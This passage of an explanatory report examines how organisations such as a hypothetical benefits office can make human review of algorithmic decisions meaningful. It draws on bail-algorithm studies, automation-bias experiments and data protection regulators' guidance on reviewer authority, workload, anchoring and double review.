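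The simplest way to choose which cases go to a person is to use the model's confidence. If the model gives a claim a 97% chance of being ineligible, it decides the claim, and if it gives a 55% chance, it defers to a person. Designers test cut-offs on past cases until the model defers as many as they want. A more elaborate method also estimates how likely a person is to get each case right, so that the model does not hand over cases that people would find even harder. Designers can also train the model and its deferral rule together.

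The gain can be large. Suppose 60% of the tool's 240 monthly errors are among the deferred claims, and reviewers with 25 minutes per claim catch 80% of the errors they see. They would correct about 115 errors. If they had spent the same time on 2,016 claims chosen at random, they would have seen about 40 errors and corrected 32. People may also prefer working this way. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which participants felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred items than on random ones.

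However, nobody would check the other 96 errors before they reached claimants, and these are the errors the tool was most confident about. The claimant whose hours fell in January might be among those affected, because her old income is clearly above the limit and would not lower the tool's confidence.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way for it to defer. The office could add a fixed rule, one of the EDPS's examples, that sends every claim with conflicting income records to a reviewer. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the claims the tool decides, since otherwise nobody would discover the errors it makes with high confidence.

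Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images showed the condition that the model had to detect. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred about 10% of all images but between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. That may be desirable, because rare cases are often difficult. In a benefits office, self-employed claimants with unusual incomes could get more human attention but wait longer for an answer.

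The researchers then tested whether the mix of images affects human accuracy. They asked 226 participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both, while in the other two groups 90% of the images were of one type. Participants were less accurate on whichever type was more common in their set. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced set, but only 62% in the set where most galaxies were smooth.

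This is surprising, since people who rarely see something usually become worse at spotting it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. An exploratory analysis of the unbalanced sets found that the more times in a row a participant had given the same answer before switching, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. Overall accuracy was lower in the unbalanced sets (65% and 66%, against 75%), but the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. The participants were online volunteers who received no feedback, so trained officials with documents to check may behave differently.

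The result still matters for the benefits office, because a deferral method that looks good in a simulation may rely on reviewers' accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. That might stop reviewers doubting a long run of refusals, but it could also make them less alert to the claim they should approve. The office would have to test this with its own staff, and during the trial it should hide the tool's provisional answers on deferred claims, because earlier research cited by Pesenti and colleagues found that showing a model's prediction anchored people's judgement.

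### Checks before launch

The office can look for most of these problems in a trial run, with old claims and no letters to claimants.

| What to check | How to check it | Reason to delay the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time 50 full reviews, including hard claims, and multiply by the number of claims that reviewers must sign | The total exceeds the hours available |
| Targets | Score an imaginary reviewer who correctly overrides 5% of recommendations | She scores worse than a colleague who signs everything |
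| Linked outcomes | Correct one person's data and run the whole allocation again | Nobody can see who else is affected, or nobody may change their result |
| Training data | Trace where each "correct answer" came from | Signed recommendations count as correct |
| Advice | Ask the supplier whether the tool adjusts its recommendations for expected compliance | It does, and reviewers cannot see the unadjusted option |
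| Deferral | Plant errors about which the tool is confident | None of them reaches a person |

The time check should use the busiest month, because reviewers who have 25 minutes per claim in June may have 10 in January. The office should also do the check before it decides on staffing. If it dismisses 30 reviewers and then finds that a proper review takes 25 minutes, it will have to recruit and train replacements while claims continue to arrive.

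Someone who is not responsible for the project's savings should run the trial and have the power to delay the launch. Outside experts can help if the office gives them access and lets them publish what they find. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement when it offered to help review the 2020 grading algorithm.

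## Choosing which decisions a human should be able to change

If the trial run shows that six reviewers cannot properly examine 12,000 claims a month, the benefits office has to decide how they should spend their time. It could have people decide every claim without a tool. This suits decisions that are rare or that have no correct answer for a tool to find, such as whether to waive a requirement because of hardship. But at 25 minutes a claim, the office would need about 36 reviewers, and they would also make mistakes.

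The office could keep the tool and have a reviewer decide every claim with the tool's recommendation on the screen. The reviewer might then open the claimant's payslip, but would have only 4.2 minutes per claim. If reviewers saw only selected claims, such as recommended refusals, they would have more time for each, but they would not catch errors in the other claims.

Alternatively, reviewers could look at a claim only when the claimant asks. The claimant often knows what the tool has missed, such as that her hours fell in January, so reviewers would waste little time on correct decisions. But this helps only people who object, and someone wrongly refused may not realise the decision was a mistake.

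Finally, the office could let the tool decide every claim and let people change the system itself by moving the threshold, correcting a rule or switching the tool off. If parliament raises the income limit, correcting one rule fixes thousands of claims. It also suits decisions that affect each other, such as liver offers, where a surgeon changing one offer cannot see the patients who would lose out. But nobody would notice when one claimant's circumstances were unusual.

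### When review removes more errors than it adds

Human review can make decisions worse. In the office's planted-error test, reviewers caught 40% of wrong recommendations and overrode 5% of correct ones. For a tool that is right 98% of the time, review at those rates would increase errors from 240 a month to 732.

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly override. Review removes *d* × *e* errors per claim and adds *f* × (1 − *e*), so it reduces the total when

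*e* / (1 − *e*) > *f* / *d*

If reviewers correct 40% of the tool's errors (*d*) and wrongly change 5% of its correct decisions (*f*), this review improves accuracy only when the tool is wrong in more than about 11% of claims.

The answer can differ between groups of claims. Suppose 200 of the 240 errors are among the 3,000 recommended refusals and 40 are among the 9,000 recommended approvals. Reviewing the refusals would give the benefit to 80 claimants who deserve it and 140 who don't. If the office considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment, that review is barely worth doing. Reviewing the approvals would stop 16 wrongful payments but wrongly refuse 448 people, which is hard to defend however the office weighs the two errors. If the six reviewers checked only the refusals, they would have almost 17 minutes for each and would probably do better than these rates.

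### The record against discretion

Statistical models generally predict better than people, and *d* and *f* are often unfavourable to human reviewers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work and cites later reviews that support it. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while the same judge, according to the economist Mullainathan, treats cases differently from day to day.

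This record concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will come to court. It is less relevant to a benefit claim that a payslip can settle. Laboratory results are also more mixed than this record suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people sometimes match the algorithm, but the best human results came from an experiment that gave participants immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right, which no judge can expect.

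Real bail decisions provide a harder test, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same criminal record, because a judge may have jailed them for something she saw in court that was not recorded in the data.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reduced the problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges received similar defendants, so the behaviour of those released by lenient judges helps to show how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the paper tried a range of assumptions about this.

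According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, the researchers' machine-learning model could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Even a model that only imitated the judges outperformed them, which suggests that inconsistency caused some of their errors.

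The model should not necessarily decide every case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024), using the same data, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing all their decisions would improve them depended on how one weighs the different goals of bail.

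In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode a tool that gave them a risk score and a recommendation. They compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who is more lenient than the tool's designers but ranks defendants in the same order will have the same rate of missed court dates and new arrests as the tool.

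Some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who received similar cases to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. For example, if a judge who releases 70% of defendants with low scores sees misconduct in 12% of those released, and a judge who releases 90% sees it in 16%, a straight line through those two points gives 18% for a judge who releases everyone. The findings depend heavily on this step. With only best-case and worst-case guesses about jailed defendants, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. Their results were similar when they extended the line in other ways.

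In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges, only about six of the 62 in the sample, did better than the tool, so for them the ability to override was valuable.

An office would struggle to identify those six judges in advance. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, at similar levels of risk, and had similar experience and political affiliations, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker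 judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The benefits office would therefore have to check whose past overrides were right, and could then send its hardest claims to those reviewers.

### Trials with and without the score

A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. Court staff calculated the score for every case, but the judge received it in only some, chosen essentially at random. In all cases the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the prosecutor sometimes added information at the hearing.

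*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. It counted two kinds of error: releasing someone without money bail who then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring money bail from someone who would have done neither without it. The second kind can't be seen in any single case, but random assignment makes the difference between the groups measurable.

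Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With it, the judge releases 620 who behave well and 130 who don't. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so if 20 more of them go free, about 20 fewer face unnecessary bail. The score has then also prevented about 20 releases of people who would not have behaved well. Nobody knows how many unnecessary bail decisions remain.

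In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of error. The judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often after seeing its recommendation, but did not decide more accurately or get better at choosing when to override it.

The researchers could also estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, but only within a range, because it would have released some people whom the judge did not. The tool would have required unnecessary money bail more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge was preferable if one unnecessary bail decision counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongful release. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary bail decision counted as only 0.35 times as bad. The tool was not clearly preferable at any weighting they tried. They also looked for the best rule for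 showing the score only in some cases, and found that it would reduce errors by just one case in 100.

This is the opposite of what Kleinberg and Angelova found, perhaps partly because the tools differ. The PSA uses the same scoring everywhere, whereas the city in Angelova's study had developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants. The Dane County results are also interim, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that all the cases went to a single judge. That judge may have been one of the few good ones.

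A second PSA trial, in Utah, suggests how much the setting matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases there. The table compares how often judges departed from the tool's recommendation, including when they could not see it.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| How the judge decided | At a hearing | From a file, without a hearing |
| Departures when the judge did not see the score | 30% of cases | 58% of cases |
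| Departures when the judge saw it | 24% of cases | 52% of cases |
| Usual direction of the departures | More lenient than the tool | Harsher than the tool |

Showing the score reduced departures from the tool's recommendation by about six percentage points in both places. In Utah this mostly meant that fewer people faced money bail when the tool had recommended against it. Whether that was an improvement depends on one's values. The more harm Imai and colleagues attributed to money bail itself, the more often they found that decisions made with the score were better. To estimate unseen outcomes, they relied on having every document the judge had. If two defendants had equivalent files and only one was released, that defendant's behaviour is a reasonable guide to how the other would have behaved.

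Errors are harder to define in sentencing, because a judge may legitimately consider more than the risk of reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations. To simulate full compliance, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. This method is weaker than random assignment, because judges may have imprisoned people for good reasons that the score missed. On that assumption, following every recommendation to avoid prison would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

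Judges' departures from the risk tool in Virginia show why it is hard to call discretion simply good or bad. An offender's age, marital status and employment all helped to predict these departures, and were associated with more lenient sentences. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may predict the risk correctly and still think that youth is a reason for mercy. But judges also departed from the tool to give black offenders longer sentences. An authority that lets judges depart from the tool to show mercy therefore also has to check which offenders benefit.

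### What a person can add

The best evidence that reviewers notice a tool's mistakes comes from a child maltreatment hotline in the United States. The screeners who decide which calls to investigate had a tool that scored the risk to the child, and a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. Screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

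The screeners had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit. Because the fault produced real errors in ordinary work, this is better evidence than a laboratory test. But it shows only that screeners resisted some bad advice. They may also have rejected good advice, and a complete assessment would have to count both, as in the formula above.

Other research supports the idea that whether human judgment helps depends on having extra facts. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and co-authors in which algorithmic predictions improved radiologists' decisions only if the radiologists also had information about the patient's context. But they also cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. A manager who meets a candidate learns facts the test doesn't capture, but some of them may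 be irrelevant and still sway the decision.

A risk score can also cover less than the reviewer needs to know. Imai and colleagues point out that the PSA predicts what a defendant will do without bail, but not whether bail would change it. Of two defendants with the same high score, one might come to court to get his bail money back, while the other might miss court anyway because he is ill. A judge who knows about the illness has a reason to treat them differently, and arranging transport may help the ill defendant more than bail.

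Some people also argue for human review on grounds other than accuracy. They believe a person who may lose her income is owed a decision-maker who can listen to her, understand why her situation matters and answer for the result. Even if the answer is no, someone has considered what she said. Levitina similarly warns that automated systems can reduce people to data points.

This is a good reason to provide human review, but it hardly justifies having a reviewer sign 100 claims a day. The Utah judges were human, yet neither defendants nor their lawyers could speak to them before the decision. An office that wants to hear people would do better to let fewer claimants talk properly with someone who can change the result than to have someone sign every file. Review on request can achieve this if the office tells claimants about it and makes it easy to use.

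The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several justifications for one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and finds none sufficient. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's proposed right would also cover concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

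Huq's proposal would protect people who never complain, because a court could order the office to repair the tool for everyone. It would also force deployers to produce evidence they often lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report how well calibrated the tools are.

But statistical calibration is a property of groups. A tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding between them. Even a much better tool can have the wrong income for one claimant, and its overall record won't show the mistake. She needs a way to submit her payslip and have the decision reconsidered. In a simple case, a machine could recalculate her income, but if she asks for a hardship waiver, a person has to judge whether her reasons are good enough. A right to a good tool therefore works better alongside human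 review than as a replacement for it.

### Justifying the tool before relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often cannot correct an algorithm as these rules require. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so governments can adopt faulty tools they might otherwise have to abandon. It also shifts responsibility from the institution that chose the tool to the employee who uses it.

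Green would require institutions to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would be able to examine the evidence.

Reviewers of individual cases can catch exceptions, as the child welfare screeners did, but that is a weak reason to launch an inaccurate tool. Suppose the benefits office's tool is right in only 80% of claims and reviewers catch 40% of its 2,400 monthly errors. A manager could truthfully report that human oversight had corrected 960 decisions. But 1,440 errors would remain, and reviewers would add another 480 if they also overrode 5% of the correct recommendations. Claimants would be much better off with a tool that was right in 98% of claims and no review, which would leave 240 errors.

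There is good reason to keep reviewing cases after launching a good tool, because even one that has passed every test will be used on claimants whose circumstances nobody anticipated. Green's proposal allows this, since an institution could justify a tool together with a review process that the institution has shown to work.

Good evidence about how people use a tool is harder to get, because it comes from using the tool. The contrast between Dane County and Utah suggests that an office cannot simply rely on results from elsewhere. After its trial run on old claims, the office could show the tool's recommendations for a small random share of new claims, while people decide the rest without it. If decisions made with the tool are no better, the only reason to extend its use may be to save time.

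The options can also be combined. With the 98% tool, the benefits office could put one official in charge of the rules and threshold, send recommended refusals to reviewers and let any claimant ask for a fresh look. Staff could decide hardship waivers without a recommendation from the tool. The law may require a person to be involved in some of these decisions regardless of the error rates.

| Option | Conditions that favour it | Evidence against it |
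|---|---|---|
| No tool | Decisions are few or depend on judgement, or nobody has shown that a tool improves them | Experienced officials often disagree about the same file |
| A person decides every case with a tool | The stakes are high, and reviewers have both relevant facts that the tool lacks and time to consider them | Overrides add more harm than they remove |
| A person decides selected cases | Errors are concentrated in cases that the office can identify in advance | Random checks find many errors among the other cases |
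| A person reviews on request | Affected people can recognise an error, and a correction can come before serious harm | Few people with wrong decisions ask for a review |
| People control the whole system | The same error affects many cases, or helping one person takes something from another | Results often depend on unusual facts about one person |

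## Setting up a review that can change the outcome

Suppose the benefits office lets its tool approve claims by itself and has reviewers decide the 3,000 a month that it recommends refusing. The review can protect those claimants only if a reviewer can notice an error, has the power to correct it and does not suffer for doing so. Data protection authorities have published several guides on how to arrange this. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and issued the final guide in July. According to its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final guide covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, as the draft did.

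The EDPS published its report in September 2025 and followed it with a checklist in May 2026. Privacy regulators from many countries adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), although the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, lists its criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. These guides agree on most points, but they are based more on known failures than on trials of the measures they recommend.

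The office should start from the EDPS report's proposal that deployers presume automation where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This means treating the system as if it operated on its own and overseeing it accordingly. The office would then have to show that its review works, and could not assume so because a person signs the letters. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law, and does not say how much reliance is heavy. It mentions an external audit which found that police followed VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence tool, in 95% of cases, but that could be appropriate if the tool was right that often. The benefits office has better evidence, because its blind test showed that the recommendation eliminated 93% of disagreements. It should therefore presume automation until a new test gives a different result.

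### Choosing reviewers and giving them authority

The office first needs people who could decide a claim without the tool. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests checking whether reviewers can do this, and whether they know how the algorithm reaches its result and how often it is wrong. If nobody knows both the benefit rules and the algorithm well enough, the draft recommends a "team in the loop", in which caseworkers decide together with a colleague who understands the algorithm.

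A reviewer's attitude to AI may matter as much as her knowledge. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the data-labelling experiment described earlier, in which participants checked suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. They had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week before, and those attitudes predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. Bonuses for good work had no consistent effect.

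However, it is safer for the office to choose reviewers by their results on test files that include both correct and wrong recommendations than simply to recruit sceptics. The participants were online workers, and people who distrust a tool that is right in 98% of claims may overturn many correct recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experienced pathologists relied less on the AI but may also have underused good advice.

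Training should show reviewers real cases in which the tool failed. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies suggesting that measures applied at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than training does. Training can also do harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recounts that, at the Polish job centres described earlier, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. A sign of harmful training is that reviewers have practised accepting recommendations but never rejecting them.

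The next step is to put the reviewer's authority in writing. The EDPS checklist includes a job description that explicitly allows her to override the system. It also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets her pause the whole system without reprisal if she suspects a systemic fault. The other guides don't go as far. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests escalation and perhaps a whistle-blowing procedure, while the Dutch and Spanish authorities concentrate on the power to change a particular decision.

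The power to halt the tool would matter if parliament raised the income limit and nobody updated the tool. Overriding one refusal helps one claimant, but the tool recommends about 150 refusals every working day. The office should write down what evidence is enough to halt it, such as three refusals in a morning that apply an old rule, and who may restart it. The office could pause only the refusals, so that most claimants would still be paid on time. Even then, some people who qualify would wait longer, so the office also needs a plan for clearing the backlog.

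Written authority to stop a system is useless if reviewers are afraid to use it. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax records with benefit claimants' reported income and produced debt notices. According to the EDPS, employees could in theory override it, but many processed notices without proper review because management put volume before accuracy. In the benefits office, a sign of this problem would be that several reviewers knew about a fault while refusals continued at the normal rate. A drill would show whether the letters stop when a reviewer calls for a halt. None of the guides reports a trial of stop-the-line authority in a working office.

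### The file, the reasons and the time

The reviewer needs the claimant's documents as well as the data the tool used. The AEPD wants her to have any further data she considers necessary for the case, and the Global Privacy Assembly suggests letting her ask the affected person questions where appropriate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that such contact can be a burden, so reviewers should learn when it is useful. The EDPS checklist, however, recommends masking sensitive data that the review does not need. This is sensible for a claimant's religion but would be harmful if it hid a medical letter that explains a gap in the claimant's work.

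The order of information matters because people tend to hold on to what they see first, which psychologists call anchoring. The Dutch draft also warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none. The benefits office should therefore open each file at the claim form and payslip, and show the score in a neutral colour.

All the regulators want reviewers to understand the reasons for an output. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, respondents to the Dutch consultation said meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. But evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians'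 choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can increase overreliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that good explanations can reduce it.

One likely reason for the difference is that, as Buçinca and colleagues argue, people often treat an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, without checking its content. An explanation that is easy to check is therefore probably more useful than one that merely sounds reasonable. For example, a reviewer who reads "income taken from last year's tax record" knows which figure to compare with the payslip, while one who reads only "income above the limit" may simply agree. If a language model writes the explanation, the office also has to check that it is true,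 because *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a proposal for accounting reviews, warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims.

The EDPS also recommends showing confidence scores. In Buçinca's experiment, one version of the advice gave the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but participants did no better with it than with an explanation alone. A tool that reads an outdated income can also give a wrong result a high confidence score. If reviewers look at the explanation or the score but not the payslip, they are using these aids in place of the check they were meant to support.

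Reviewers need enough time for any of this to help. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sees no single right amount of time and suggests measuring how long reviewers take. The AEPD gives the example of someone who has to review 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which means reading 21 pages a minute. When there are too many cases to review one by one, the Global Privacy Assembly would consider analysing samples instead. The EDPS also accepts sampling, but warns that it finds errors after they have taken effect and may miss people outside the sample.

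In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure appeared to strengthen the AI's influence on pathologists' final judgements. In the design workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The workshops did not measure whether meeting these wishes would help reviewers catch more errors.

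At 25 minutes a claim, a reviewer can decide 16 claims a day, so the office needs ten reviewers for its 3,000 recommended refusals. This daily limit fails if managers turn it into a quota. Signs of that would be every reviewer finishing exactly 16 claims a day and spending much less time on the last few than on the first. No guide cites a trial of workload limits in a benefits office.

### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

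The office could make reviewers decide each claim before they see the tool's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes other forms, including checklists and a requirement to consider an alternative.

The regulators are cautious about having reviewers decide before they see the system's output. The EDPS says that operators may decide first if the task is not urgent, and that auditors should assess which order works better. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes deciding first mainly as a test of whether reviewers have room for their own judgement. The Global Privacy Assembly asks organisations to find out whether anchoring affects their reviewers. The AEPD does not mention the order.

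The main evidence comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who showed pictures of meals to 199 online workers in the United States. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a similar-tasting replacement. Most participants received advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The table shows the results for the first choice, with those three forcing designs combined.

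| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause than for having them decide first. Participants found these designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited significantly.

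Forcing also hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% with a forcing step. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, an office whose tool errs in only 2% of claims could cause far more errors by making reviewers doubt correct recommendations than it prevented by helping them catch wrong ones. A trained reviewer with a payslip should do better than a lay person estimating carbohydrates, so the office has to measure both effects among its own staff.

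Online experiments may also exaggerate automation bias, the problem that forcing is meant to solve. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing tasks like their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. But even experts who decide first can be misled, as some physicians were when they tested the medical assistant CORA.

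In the benefits office, hiding the recommendation would achieve little by itself, because reviewers know that every claim in their queue is a recommended refusal. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. If the office added 1,000 recommended approvals a month, they would make up a quarter of the queue, and reviewers could no longer assume that the tool had recommended refusal. The office would need three more reviewers, but it would also discover some of the tool's wrongful approvals.

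*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory checks meant to make people reflect can use up scarce time and become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. The step has become a formality if reviewers enter a first answer within seconds and then switch to the tool's. Reviewers who keep their first answer even when the tool has correctly spotted a missing document have become too attached to it.

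### Equal effort and recorded reasons

Accepting a recommendation should take a reviewer as many clicks and as much writing as rejecting it. The best evidence that unequal effort matters comes from Beck and colleagues, who randomly assigned some participants to do extra work when they found an error. They did not test what happens when accepting also takes extra work.

The guides differ most on when reviewers should document or justify their decisions. The Global Privacy Assembly wants reviewers to document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the AI's. The EDPS checklist calls for a record of every override, although it also calls for evidence of the grounds for all decisions. The Dutch draft is more balanced, since it says reviewers should be able to justify both accepting and rejecting a recommendation. An office that asked for reasons only when reviewers rejected a recommendation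 would repeat the fault that Privacy International criticised in the Home Office's immigration tool.

The benefits office could ask reviewers to briefly record the fact that decided each claim and the document that proves it. At half a minute per claim, this would take 25 hours a month for 3,000 claims. Reviewers may start copying entries from one claim to another. The same sentence under hundreds of refusals would be an obvious sign of this, and a reason that cites a payslip the reviewer never opened would be a clearer one. A drop-down menu of standard reasons would make copying harder to detect, because identical entries would be normal.

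Keeping records can also make reviewers afraid to overrule the system. The handbook for Poland's profiling tool told staff that the system recorded any change, and the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that staff rarely went against the tool for fear of punishment. The Global Privacy Assembly recommends judging reviewers on whether they did the task diligently, whatever the outcome of the decision. The Dutch authority would give reviewers feedback on their accuracy and let the organisation assess their work, but not punish them for a mistake. These approaches are compatible if managers use wrong decisions for training and discipline only reviewers who did not read the file.

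Managers should not set a target for overrides. Suppose 200 of the 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong and the office demands an override rate of 10%. Reviewers would have to reverse 300 refusals, and at least 100 of those reversals would be mistakes. A rate that matches the target every month, or jumps in the last week, is a sign that reviewers are reversing decisions to meet the target. The AEPD warns of the opposite restriction, a limit on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute.

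### A second reviewer for grave cases

The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to independently check any decision that has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Applied literally, this rule would cover every refused benefit and double the review work. The AEPD asks for more than one supervisor only in some cases. The benefits office could reserve a second review for decisions to stop an existing payment or accuse a claimant of fraud.

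The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it, from parallel review, in which each decides without knowing the other's answer. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 64%. If the second always agrees with the first, they will catch only 40%. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each wrongly disputes 5% of correct recommendations, together they will dispute almost 10%, so the office needs someone to settle disagreements. The EDPS checklist includes such a tie-breaker and a record of how often reviewers disagree.

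Two people who see the same recommendation may make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues note that when reviewers have all seen the same AI suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work. The second reviewer should therefore record her own answer before she sees the score or her colleague's answer, and the two can then discuss the case. Parallel reviews of this kind also make deference easier to detect, because the office can compare how often reviewers disagree in them and in a sample of sequential reviews. If the two reviewers disagree in 8% of parallel reviews but almost never in sequential ones, the second is probably deferring to the first.

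The EDPS refers to a laboratory study of the "four-eyes principle", but none of the guides reports a trial of double review in a benefits office. A second reviewer could make the first one less careful if each expects the other to find the mistakes.

### Test errors and clusters of overrides

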